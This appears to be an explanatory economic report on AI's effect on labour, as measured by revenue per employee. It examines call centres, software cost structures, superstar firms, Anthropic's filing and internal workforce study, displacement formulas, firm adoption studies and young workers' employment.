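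Revelio and the Philippine association may both be right. The association's segment includes other business process work as well as phone support, and employment can rise in one country while it falls worldwide. AI may also help move work to poorer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of a barrier. Fortune cites earlier research in which an automatic translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. If AI helps a Filipino agent serve customers whom an American agent used to serve, the same technology reduces employment in one country and increases it in the other.

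AI may have replaced workers in the Philippines despite growth there, as Punongbayan points out, because employers might have hired even more people without it. Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that the industry's export revenue is still rising while job growth slows, which would raise revenue per employee. The industry has also lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an ambitious forecast, since the old target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year. Proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres could also discourage hiring.

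Survey answers from employers suggest that much of AI's effect so far is on hiring. In Gartner's *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025), 55% of 321 customer service leaders said their staffing was stable while they handled more customers. Gartner takes this as evidence that AI augments service workers. AI could also be substituting for labour, if the firms would otherwise have hired more agents for the extra work.

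### Software and the cost of another copy

The second cause of high revenue per employee that predates AI is the cost structure of software. Writing a program takes skilled people months or years, but supplying it to one more customer costs almost nothing. Suppose 50 people build an app and charge $10 a year for it. With one million customers, revenue is $10 million, or $200,000 per employee. To serve ten million, the company might need ten more people for support. Revenue would then be $100 million, or $1.67 million per employee, although the programmers did the same work. A law firm with ten times as many clients would need nearly ten times as many lawyers.

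Tunguz (2023) compared revenue per employee at four listed software companies in 2013 and 2023. The last column adjusts his figures for the 34% inflation he reports over the decade.

| Company | 2013 ($) | 2023 ($) | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 291,000 | 382,000 | +31% | −2% |
| Veeva | 258,000 | 308,000 | +19% | −11% |
| Workday | 134,000 | 336,000 | +151% | +87% |
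| ServiceNow | 226,000 | 354,000 | +57% | +17% |

Average revenue per employee at the four companies rose by 52% before inflation and 13% after it. Workday, which started lowest, gained the most, and the two companies that started highest fell behind inflation. This suggests that much of the gain comes while a company's revenue catches up with the staff it has already hired. Although copying software costs almost nothing, revenue per employee does not rise indefinitely, because software companies keep hiring people to sell and to develop new products.

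Low copying costs also help one or two companies take most of a market. A company with many customers can spread its development costs across all of them, so it can spend more on the product or charge less than a smaller rival. Some products also have network effects, meaning each user makes the product more valuable to the others. A messaging app, for example, is of little use to someone whose friends are on another one. The company that wins such a market may have very few employees for its number of customers.

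### Instagram and WhatsApp

Two purchases by Facebook became the standard examples of how few people a valuable software company needs. In 2012, Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for the photo-sharing app Instagram, which had 13 employees and about 30 million users. In 2014, it agreed to pay $19 billion for the messaging app WhatsApp, which had 55 employees and about 450 million users. The prices were about $77 million and $345 million per employee.

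Instagram had no revenue when Facebook bought it. WhatsApp had revenue of $10.2 million in 2013, according to accounts Facebook later filed, or about $185,000 for each of its 55 employees. That is slightly below the $200,000 Tunguz gives for a traditional subscription software company. Facebook was paying for users and their expected future value, so the two purchases are precedents for high valuations per employee, not high revenue per employee.

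Instagram also depended on other companies' staff. It rented its servers from Amazon, whose employees ran the data centres. After Facebook bought it, Instagram could use Facebook's engineers and advertising sales staff, and its own team grew into the hundreds within a few years. WhatsApp stayed small for longer. Wired reported in 2015 that it had about 50 engineers for 900 million users.

Facebook's headcount grew almost sixteenfold between the end of 2012 and the end of 2021, from 4,619 to 71,970 employees, according to its annual reports. Annual revenue grew even faster, from $5.1 billion to $117.9 billion, so revenue per employee rose from about $1.1 million to $1.6 million. The ratio was therefore already very high and rising before ChatGPT was released.

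Instagram's 13 employees are often compared with the more than 140,000 that the photography company Kodak had at its peak in the 1980s. Kodak had shed most of those jobs before Instagram launched in 2010, so the comparison does not show a small software company replacing a large industrial one. Digital cameras and then smartphones replaced film, and many people worked in the factories that made these devices. Comparing two companies' headcounts is a poor way to measure substitution when the replacement came from several other industries.

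### Superstar firms

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) examined whether the growth of dominant companies could explain why workers receive a smaller share of income. They used US census data from 1982 onwards on firms in manufacturing, retail, wholesale, services, finance, and utilities and transport. In their model, superstar firms are among the most productive in their industry. They can charge less than their rivals and still have a higher markup (the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit).

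In the model, a firm's labour share equals a constant, set by how much its production relies on labour, divided by its markup. If the constant is 0.75, a firm with a markup of 1.25 has a labour share of 60%, and a firm with a markup of 1.5 has a labour share of 50%. If both firms pay an average of $80,000, value added per employee is $133,000 at the first and $160,000 at the second, even though they rely on labour to the same extent in production.

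An industry's average can also change without any firm changing. Suppose the leading firms have a labour share of 50% and the rest have 70%. If the leaders grow from 20% to 50% of the industry's value added, the industry's labour share falls from 66% to 60%. If average pay stays the same, value added per employee rises by 10%.

Autor and colleagues found the pattern that the model predicts:

- Sales became more concentrated in the leading firms across most American industries.
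- The labour share fell furthest in the industries where concentration rose most.
- Most of the fall came from sales and value added moving between firms. The labour share of the average firm changed much less.
- Productivity and innovation grew faster in the industries that were becoming more concentrated.

Similar patterns appeared in other OECD countries. Autor and colleagues argue from this that weak American competition policy is not the main explanation, because European authorities had acted more aggressively against large firms. Employment figures understate the change, since superstar firms often have high sales and relatively few workers. Even so, companies with a workforce of over 5,000 accounted for 34% of American employment in 2016, up from 28% in 1987.

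Technology may still have contributed to these results. Autor and colleagues list cheaper computing and software among the possible reasons for the leaders' advantage, because large firms can more easily bear the fixed cost of adopting them. Walmart, for example, spent heavily on systems to track its supplies and stock that smaller retailers might not have been able to afford. Such technology can raise revenue per employee at the leader and reduce employment at its competitors, even if it automates few tasks at either.

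### From precedent to present cause

The precedents show that high revenue per employee is possible without AI, but not that contractors, copying costs or market dominance caused a particular rise in 2025 or 2026. These older causes can also combine with AI. A company that has documented a task well enough to outsource it may find the task easier to automate later. Cheaper software development could let a smaller team reach the scale at which copying costs matter.

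The software era provides a baseline for how fast revenue per employee normally rises. Tunguz roughly estimates 15–20% a year between a software company's second and eighth years, 5–10% for the next seven years and 1–5% after that. A six-year-old software company that has doubled its revenue per employee in four years, a rise of about 19% a year, is within the normal range. The same increase at a 25-year-old software company would need another explanation, such as AI, a large layoff or the sale of a labour-intensive division.

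The baseline is weaker for companies that sell AI. They pay for compute whenever a customer uses their models, so serving an additional customer costs them much more than it costs a conventional software company.

Research on superstar firms suggests comparing an industry's average revenue per employee with that of its median firm. If the average rises because sales are moving to a few leaders, the median may barely change. The median should rise too if most firms are using AI to do work that employees used to do and are keeping some of the savings. The test is less useful early on, when perhaps only the largest firms have reorganised their work around AI, because under either explanation the leaders would gain and other firms would change little.

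## Revenue per employee at AI companies

The companies that develop the leading AI models have some of the highest revenue per employee of any large business, even though they pay for compute every time a customer uses a model. Anthropic's ratio for the 12 months to September 2026 is $6.6 million, about 30% above the $5.1 million that Epoch AI calculated for Nvidia.

### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch compared OpenAI and Anthropic with the technology companies in the Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of the world's largest listed companies, and charted Nvidia, Google, Apple and Meta individually. Revenue per employee in the 2025 financial year was about $2.5 million at Apple and Meta and $2.1 million at Google's parent, Alphabet, according to their annual reports. Nvidia's ratio is higher, partly because it designs chips and pays other firms to make them.

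The figures for the two AI companies are less reliable because they come from company statements and press reports that appeared at irregular times, and Epoch had to extrapolate the staff counts. Epoch warns that a staff count reported in the news may already be months old.

*"An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention"* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put Anthropic's workforce at more than 3,500 in October 2026, when the company had about 5,300 employees. Dividing its revenue of about $35 billion by 3,500 gives $10 million per employee, which is 50% too high. If the workforce grew at a steady rate, it passed 3,500 around the end of April, so the count was probably about five months old. Epoch can correct this kind of error by extrapolation only if it knows when the company made the count.

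### Thirteen times the revenue

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, gave outsiders better figures. Companies in the United States file this form before selling shares to the public. The filing's figures, as reported by EconoTimes, imply that revenue grew about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, while the workforce grew about 2.7-fold, from roughly 1,950 to 5,300.

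Anthropic's revenue per employee rose almost fivefold, from $1.4 million, while the company hired more than 3,000 people. If it had earned the same revenue without hiring anyone, the ratio would have been about $18 million. AI may have done work that Anthropic would otherwise have hired even more people to do, but the ratio does not measure how many.

Customer demand explains much more of the rise. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely more than double it in a year. You and Bye suggest that the latest acceleration may have come from coding agents, which became good enough for much wider use around the release of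 Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

They also compare the surge from coding agents with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then about threefold in 2024. The current surge could fade in the same way, unless AI becomes able to take on large projects or automate office work outside programming.

Anthropic's quarterly results are consistent with a surge. The staff numbers for March and June below are estimates that assume steady growth.

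| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Employees at end of quarter | Revenue per employee, scaled up to a year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.8 | 3,230 | 5.9 |
| Second | 11.5 | 4,140 | 11.1 |
| Third | 17.0 | 5,300 | 12.8 |

Anthropic's revenue per employee almost doubled in the second quarter and rose by about 15% in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the company's S-1 filing in detail, expects that growth picked up again in the fourth quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

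### Compute and payroll

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 19 cents of each dollar of revenue on personnel, down from 46 cents a year earlier, and 55 cents on compute and infrastructure. The personnel share fell because revenue rose by 1,300% while personnel costs rose by 486%.

Annualized personnel costs also rose to about $1.9 million per employee, assuming the workforce grew steadily, from about $0.9 million a year earlier. Most of the increase came from shares granted to staff, whose cost depends on how investors value the company.

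Based on the same headcount estimate, Anthropic's annualized value added per employee was at most $4.5 million in the first half, compared with $10 million in revenue.

Anthropic's revenue per employee reached a new high in the third quarter, but the company made an operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to short-term computing contracts, which cost almost $1 million per employee in three months. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on compute, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The people who build and run the data centres work for other companies, so Anthropic's headcount excludes them, much as Google's excludes its contractors.

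### Gross and net revenue

AI companies differ in how they record sales made through cloud providers. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue (gross booking) and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (net booking). US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

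Suppose a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20. The AI company's revenue is $100 under the gross method and $80 under the net method, so its revenue per employee is 25% higher under the gross method for the same staff and work. Value added is $80 in both cases, because the provider's cut is a purchase from another firm.

The difference is large at OpenAI. Several news outlets reported in September 2026 that its run-rate revenue was $70 billion, but the figure under its own accounting was about $50 billion. OpenAI had adjusted it upward because investors wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. If OpenAI had 6,000 employees, for example, its revenue per employee would be $11.7 million with the adjustment and $8.3 million without it. The adjusted figure is about 40% higher whatever the headcount.

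Net booking can also raise revenue per employee when customers merely change how they buy. If a customer who bought OpenAI's models through a cloud provider started paying OpenAI directly, OpenAI's revenue would rise without any extra use of AI. For these reasons, ranking Anthropic's reported revenue per employee against OpenAI's is misleading unless both are calculated on the same basis.

### Startups built on other companies' models

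Some much smaller companies that build products on these models also have high ratios. In July 2025, TechCrunch reported that Lovable, a Swedish startup that turns written descriptions into software, had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after launch, with 45 full-time employees. That is about $2.2 million per employee, close to the figures for Google and Meta.

Lovable pays AI companies, including Anthropic, for the models behind its product. If 40% of its revenue went to them, its value added would be $60 million, or $1.3 million per employee. Famous startups like Lovable are also a poor guide to the typical AI startup, since AI-first firms in the KeyBanc survey of software companies had less recurring revenue per employee than the others. Many of Lovable's customers may never have intended to pay a programmer, in which case the product creates new software more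 often than it replaces someone's work.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic published a study of its own workforce ten days before it filed to sell shares. The study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), argues that the company "could be a leading indicator" of how AI will change hiring and work elsewhere, because it has reorganised so much of its work around AI. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the researchers used personnel records, logs of AI agents' activity, calendars, Slack messages and hiring managers' scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees. This is far more detail than outsiders can get about any company.

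**Agent hours.** Agents' total working hours passed employees' in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct in live sessions worked six hours for every human hour. But agents spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person to respond. If the six hours include the waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours per human hour. An agent hour also doesn't replace a human hour, since one engineer can run several agents on work that nobody would have done by hand.

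**Junior hiring.** Since early 2025, the junior share of new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all technical staff from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that the company tripled in size, so the number of junior staff may have grown even as their share fell. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce, according to IT之家's Chinese summary, *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构* (2026). Combined with the headcounts in the filing, these percentages imply roughly 120 junior technical employees at the start of 2025 and 415 by autumn 2026. Had the junior share stayed at 21%, there would be about 620.

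The roughly 200 missing posts may be partly a result of AI. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of it, according to Tencent Technology's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). The number of junior staff also grew more slowly in roles where staff used Claude for more complex work. But a rich and famous company can also choose to hire experienced people, and many growing firms prefer them. The managers' answers are the study's best evidence that AI replaced labour, but they don't measure how many jobs it replaced.

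Outsourcing may also have played a part. Anthropic kept its administrative staff small by using agents and automated review, and by sending support tickets to an outside company.

Engineers added five times as much code per person to the shared code base as they had six months earlier. Sales staff closed more deals each, and lawyers processed more contracts. To separate the effect of AI from differences between people, Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users, because heavy users may always have been more productive, but it is weaker than an experiment, because an employee might adopt a tool just when a busy project begins.

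More commits also do not necessarily mean more useful software, since an agent that saves its work in many small steps raises the count without producing more software. Anthropic acknowledges that more code does not mean better code or better business results, though it has seen no sign of falling quality so far. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) criticizes the study for treating idle agents as a problem without discussing whether keeping them busy matters to the business.

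People are now the limit on how much the agents can do. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. The share of live Claude sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 firms. AI raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so software output and employment changed by less than the coding gains would suggest.

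Anthropic also moved people whose tasks AI took over. A design team that used to write short text for the company's website switched to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Such moves are easy when a company triples in size, but the same automation might have led to layoffs at a firm with flat sales.

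Anthropic has an interest in the results because it sells the product that the study credits with higher output and was about to sell shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) says that researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing for this reason. The personnel figures are probably sound, because a company about to go public takes a legal risk if it misstates them. The explanation that AI caused the changes and the suggestion that other companies will follow deserve more caution. Few other companies have staff who build the tools they use, early access to new models, or revenue that grows 13-fold in a year.

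### Vendor revenue as a measure of labour replaced

Rather than looking at how many people AI companies employ, some analysts look at what their customers pay. If firms buy AI in place of labour, then the revenue of AI companies could measure how much labour AI has replaced, and could do so long before employment statistics change. The newsletter writer amkhal (2026), in *30x in 15 Months*, turns this into a formula:

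jobs displaced = (AI revenue × substitution share × capture multiplier) ÷ average wage

The substitution share is the part of AI revenue that comes from replacing labour. The capture multiplier is the labour income replaced for each dollar spent on AI. If a firm pays $10,000 for AI and no longer needs a $200,000 contractor, the multiplier is 20.

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run-rate revenue of $69 billion in May 2026. Multiplying that by a substitution share of 40% and a multiplier of 12, then dividing by an average wage of $100,000, gives 3.3 million lost jobs. amkhal thinks these losses are mostly invisible because they take the form of unfilled vacancies, weaker pay and lost work abroad.

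The multiplier comes from a study by Ryan Stevens of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. Stevens compared firms' spending on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, spending on AI rose by 3 cents for every dollar that freelance spending fell, which implies a multiplier of 33. Among the next most reliant firms, it rose by 30 cents, which implies 3.3. amkhal lowers both figures because marketplaces take fees and many freelancers find other work, and settles on 12.

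The tenfold gap between neighbouring groups is a reason to interpret the multipliers cautiously. A very high multiplier means that firms cut a lot of freelance work and bought very little AI. AI could be that cheap, but the firms could also have cut the work for another reason, such as a smaller budget or a decision to hire permanent staff. Stevens tried to isolate the effect of ChatGPT by comparing firms that had relied on freelancers to different degrees. That method fails if the firms that relied on them most were going to cut back more anyway.

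The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Substitution share | Multiplier | Average wage | Jobs displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | $100,000 | 5.5 million |
| 40% | 12 | $100,000 | 3.3 million |
| 20% | 3 | $60,000 | 0.7 million |
| 20% | 3 | $100,000 | 0.4 million |

amkhal describes the third row as the conservative end of the range, but a lower wage increases the number of jobs, so the fourth row is more conservative. As a check, amkhal adds up estimates of missing vacancies, lost pay and graduates in worse jobs, and gets 2.4 million in the United States. Half of that total is $120 billion of lower pay divided by $100,000, which counts people who kept their jobs as if they had lost them. The other parts also rest on guesses about how much of each change to blame on AI.

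A stronger test is to look for the missing jobs in the occupations that use AI most. At the end of 2025, when combined run-rate revenue was $30 billion, amkhal's preferred inputs would have implied about 1.4 million missing jobs, roughly 900,000 of them in the United States. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 using data on what people do with Claude. Real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the most exposed occupations after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. They count 5.8 million affected workers. If all the missing American jobs had been in those occupations, about one in six jobs there would have disappeared, and they should have detected that. Their data might not include losses among freelancers, and slower hiring of young people could be too small to show up in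 total employment. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports such a slowdown since 2024 for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed professions.

The substitution share is the most doubtful input. amkhal takes it from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, which separate tasks the model does on its own from those where a person stays involved. But a model can do a task on its own that nobody would have been paid to do. In an August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers, Anthropic found that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Some use isn't paid work. Anthropic (2026) reports in its June Economic Index that conversations shift at weekends from business letters and slides towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

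Businesses may also be buying more output from the staff they already have. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers and found that those who adopted coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to code) than they would have otherwise. Suppose a team of 100 engineers merges 1,000 pull requests a month, and AI costs $1,000 a month per engineer. With 24% more output each, the business can keep all 100 engineers and merge 1,240, or keep 81 and still merge 1,000. The AI company earns more if the business keeps everyone ($100,000 a month) than if it cuts 19 jobs ($81,000).

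Revenue also depends on price. If competition halved the price of AI and customers used the same amount, the formula would give half as many displaced jobs, although the AI would be doing the same work. Gross revenue is the better measure for this purpose because it includes everything customers paid. Adding Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue therefore understates spending.

Customers' accounts support a more modest version of the argument. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often came from reorganising roles. These companies are all Anthropic customers and may not be typical, but some of what they pay Anthropic is evidently replacing people they would have hired. Working out how much requires comparing each customer's AI bill with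 its payroll and its payments to contractors.

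## Headcount at firms that adopt AI

Most of the work that AI could take over is done at the companies that buy AI, not at the few that sell it. If AI is replacing labour, firms that use it should have fewer staff or more revenue per employee than similar firms that do not. Neither difference is clear so far. Hiring, especially of young people, has changed more than headcount, and economists disagree about how much of that change AI has caused.

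### Seven giants and the other 493

According to the investment firm Apollo, revenue per employee at seven technology giants (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) has risen from about $550,000 to about $800,000 since 2022. It has been flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies.

The timing fits the spread of generative AI, but several of the seven companies sell AI or the equipment it runs on. Nvidia's annual reports show that its revenue rose from $27 billion in its 2023 financial year to $130 billion in its 2025 financial year. The seven companies employ a little over two million people, so Nvidia's extra sales alone raised the group's average revenue per employee by more than $40,000, about a sixth of the total rise. That money came from customers buying AI chips, and Nvidia would have earned it even if its own staff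 had never used AI.

Apollo's split also doesn't separate companies that use AI from companies that don't. Separating them is hard because adopters were different to begin with. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, matched accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, with the finances of American listed companies. In 2024, the median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, while the median non-adopter had $210 million and 424 employees. Dividing the medians gives roughly $775,000 per employee for adopters and $494,000 for non-adopters.

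Much of that gap probably existed before the companies bought the product. Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, found that companies with higher revenue per employee in one year were more likely to adopt in the next, even after accounting for size, industry and assets. The difference was small. A company with 2.7 times the revenue per employee of another was 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to adopt. Still, a simple comparison of users with non-users would show a large gap in favour of AI even if AI had no effect.

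### The same companies over time

A better method is to compare each company with itself before and after it adopts AI. Yu and colleagues did this for S&P 500 companies over 2016–2025, scoring each company's adoption from its annual filings and removing changes that affected all companies in the same year. The table converts their estimates into percentages, relative to a company with no adoption.

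| Level of adoption | Revenue per employee, technology | Revenue per employee, other sectors | Headcount, technology | Headcount, other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | −7% | −4% | +8% | −6% |
| Pilot | −9% | −4% | +11% | −2% |
| Used in production | −7% | −1% | +28% | −6% |
| Deeply integrated | −7% | 0% | +44% | +22% |

Deep adopters in technology have 44% more staff and slightly less revenue per employee, which implies about a third more revenue. They look like growing companies rather than automating ones. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that large companies adopt AI first, because they have more data and can spread the fixed costs over more sales. A growing firm can still be substituting AI for workers, as in the earlier example of a firm that meets higher demand without hiring.

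Outside technology, headcount is 2–6% lower at the first three levels of adoption. That could be an early sign of AI replacing workers, but revenue per employee is lower too, so revenue fell by more than headcount did. A struggling company might both cut staff and start looking into AI.

The adoption scores are also rough, because they depend on what companies choose to write in their filings. Block, the payments company, scored 4 out of 5 in 2016, mostly 3 in the years between, and 4 again in 2025, although its use of AI was surely far greater by then. At the sector level, however, the scores have a correlation of 0.87 with AI spending among customers of Ramp, the expenses company.

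Few companies have adopted AI deeply enough to provide much evidence about its effect on headcount. In 2025, 21% of S&P 500 companies used AI in production or had integrated it deeply, up from 5% in 2022, and two thirds of that 21% were technology companies. Only 19 companies outside technology reached the highest level of adoption, so the 22% rise in headcount among them comes from a very small sample.

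### Gains that executives feel

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. It asked how much AI had raised output per worker at their companies, and how much it had changed revenue and employment. It then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get the implied change in revenue per employee. If AI raised a company's revenue by 1% and cut its staff by 0.5%, the implied gain is 1.5%.

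| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in output per worker that executives reported | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by their answers on revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The executives perceived a productivity gain in 2025 three times as large as their own answers on revenue and staff implied. For at least three quarters of the companies, the implied gain was zero or negative. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue rises with a delay and that better quality doesn't immediately bring in more money. Executives may also overestimate what AI has done, particularly if they approved the spending on it.

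A 0.6% gain is too small to see in company accounts. At a company with $300,000 of revenue per employee, it amounts to $1,800 each, which an ordinary price rise or one large contract could exceed. Even if the executives are right, the study of S&P 500 companies could not have detected a gain that small.

The expected effects on jobs are also small. Executives' answers, weighted to represent the American economy, imply that AI will reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Executives at large companies expect to lose 0.7% of their staff to AI, while those at small companies expect slight growth. Executives also expect the share of employment in routine clerical jobs to fall by more than two percentage points over three years, mostly at large companies, and skilled technical jobs to grow, mostly at small ones. If they are right, changes in headcount at large listed companies would overstate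 national job losses.

Executives at these companies said making production more efficient was a more important reason for buying AI than cutting labour costs. The average ratings were 2.9 for efficiency and 2.0 for labour costs, on a scale from 0 (not a motive) to 4 (extremely important).

The executives' forecast is compatible with the study Palagashvili cites, in which more than 95% of AI-using firms reported no change in employment. If the other 5% had each cut a tenth of their staff, and all firms were the same size, employment at AI-using firms would have fallen by 0.5%. Neither survey reliably counts the people firms would have hired without AI. This omission matters because the companies Anthropic interviewed described few layoffs but less hiring.

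### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can fall before it rises when firms adopt a technology that requires them to reorganise. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021, because a graph of it dips and then climbs past its starting point. Productivity dips at first because staff spend paid hours cleaning up data, rewriting procedures and learning the new tools, which produces nothing the firm can sell.

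Suppose a firm has 100 employees and revenue of $20 million. It assigns ten people to reorganise its work around AI, then gradually returns them to their previous work as the tools make everyone else more productive.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reorganising the work | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Productivity gain for the other staff | 0% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Revenue per employee if 100 people stay and customers buy all they produce ($) | 200,000 | 189,000 | 218,500 | 245,000 |
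| Staff needed if revenue stays at $20 million | 100 | 105 | 92 | 82 |

At a firm on a J-curve, AI does some of the work in the first year, but revenue per employee falls and headcount rises. Anyone watching either measure would conclude that AI had failed. Both measures reverse in the second year, after tasks have moved from people to machines. Revenue per employee is therefore a lagging indicator of substitution at these firms.

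Yu and colleagues found something like a J-curve in profits. Outside technology, net profit margins were 2–3 percentage points lower at companies exploring or piloting AI than at companies with no adoption, and 12.6 points higher at those that had integrated it deeply. When they compared companies only with others in the same sector and year, the gain from deep integration remained, but the dip was no longer statistically significant. The gain comes from the same 19 companies, which may have integrated AI most deeply because they expected to benefit most. Revenue per employee outside technology was about 4% lower in the early stages and only returned to its starting level after deep integration.

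In each of the four sectors that Baslandze and colleagues examined, the gain executives felt in 2025 was about the same size as the gain they expected to appear in revenue per employee in 2026, which suggests a lag of about a year. However, the 2026 figure is a forecast from the same executives, who could have been too optimistic about both gains.

A weakness of the J-curve explanation is that it is consistent with almost any disappointing result. A firm with no gains might be investing, or might have bought something useless. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow companies for several years after deep adoption. Outside technology, only about 1% of S&P 500 companies had integrated AI deeply in 2022 and 5.7% in 2025, so very few can be followed for that long yet.

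### Why hiring changes first

A firm that needs fewer people can usually shrink by not replacing everyone who leaves. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 150 of whom leave in a normal year, and AI removes the need for 50 jobs. Dismissing 50 people would mean severance pay, bad publicity and the loss of staff who know the business. Hiring 100 people instead of 150 costs nothing and is easy to reverse if the AI works less well than expected.

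Suppose a company with 1,000 staff would normally hire 150 people to replace those who leave, but because of AI it no longer needs to fill 50 of those posts. Its hiring falls by a third and its headcount by only 5%. If its sales were growing and it would otherwise have added 50 posts, it would hire 150 people instead of 200, and its headcount would stay at 1,000. The effect of AI therefore appears sooner and more strongly in hiring figures than in headcount figures.

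Slower hiring affects young people most because they make up a larger share of recruits than of existing staff. Suppose 150 of the company's 1,000 employees are under 26, and 60 of the 150 people it hires in a normal year are too. If it hires a third fewer people of every age, it ends the year with 20 fewer young employees than usual, a 13% drop, and 30 fewer older ones, a 3.5% drop. This happens even though the company has not singled out young people and AI may not be doing junior tasks. A hiring freeze would have a similar effect whatever its cause.

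### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from ADP, a payroll company that handles the pay of one in six American workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and compares workers aged 22–25 in the more and less exposed ones.

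Employment of these young workers fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. About half of the current gap reflects growth in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs lost them.

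Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Three details fit substitution by AI:

- The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left.
- Young workers lost ground mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers.
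- Young workers' employment fell in jobs that rely on knowledge anyone can write down and teach. Experienced workers' employment rose in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, which suggests part of it comes from a weaker job market for graduates in general. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

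The most important doubt about a firm-based measure is that an exposed occupation could shrink merely because the firms that employ many people in it are cutting jobs of all kinds. An earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) controlled for such firm-level shocks and still found a 16% relative decline in employment. With improved data in 2026, similar estimates pointed in the same direction but depended more on the choice of statistical model.

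The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), which uses records that follow graduates directly, finds that employment among new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects was initially five percentage points lower and their earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 when compared with earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result.

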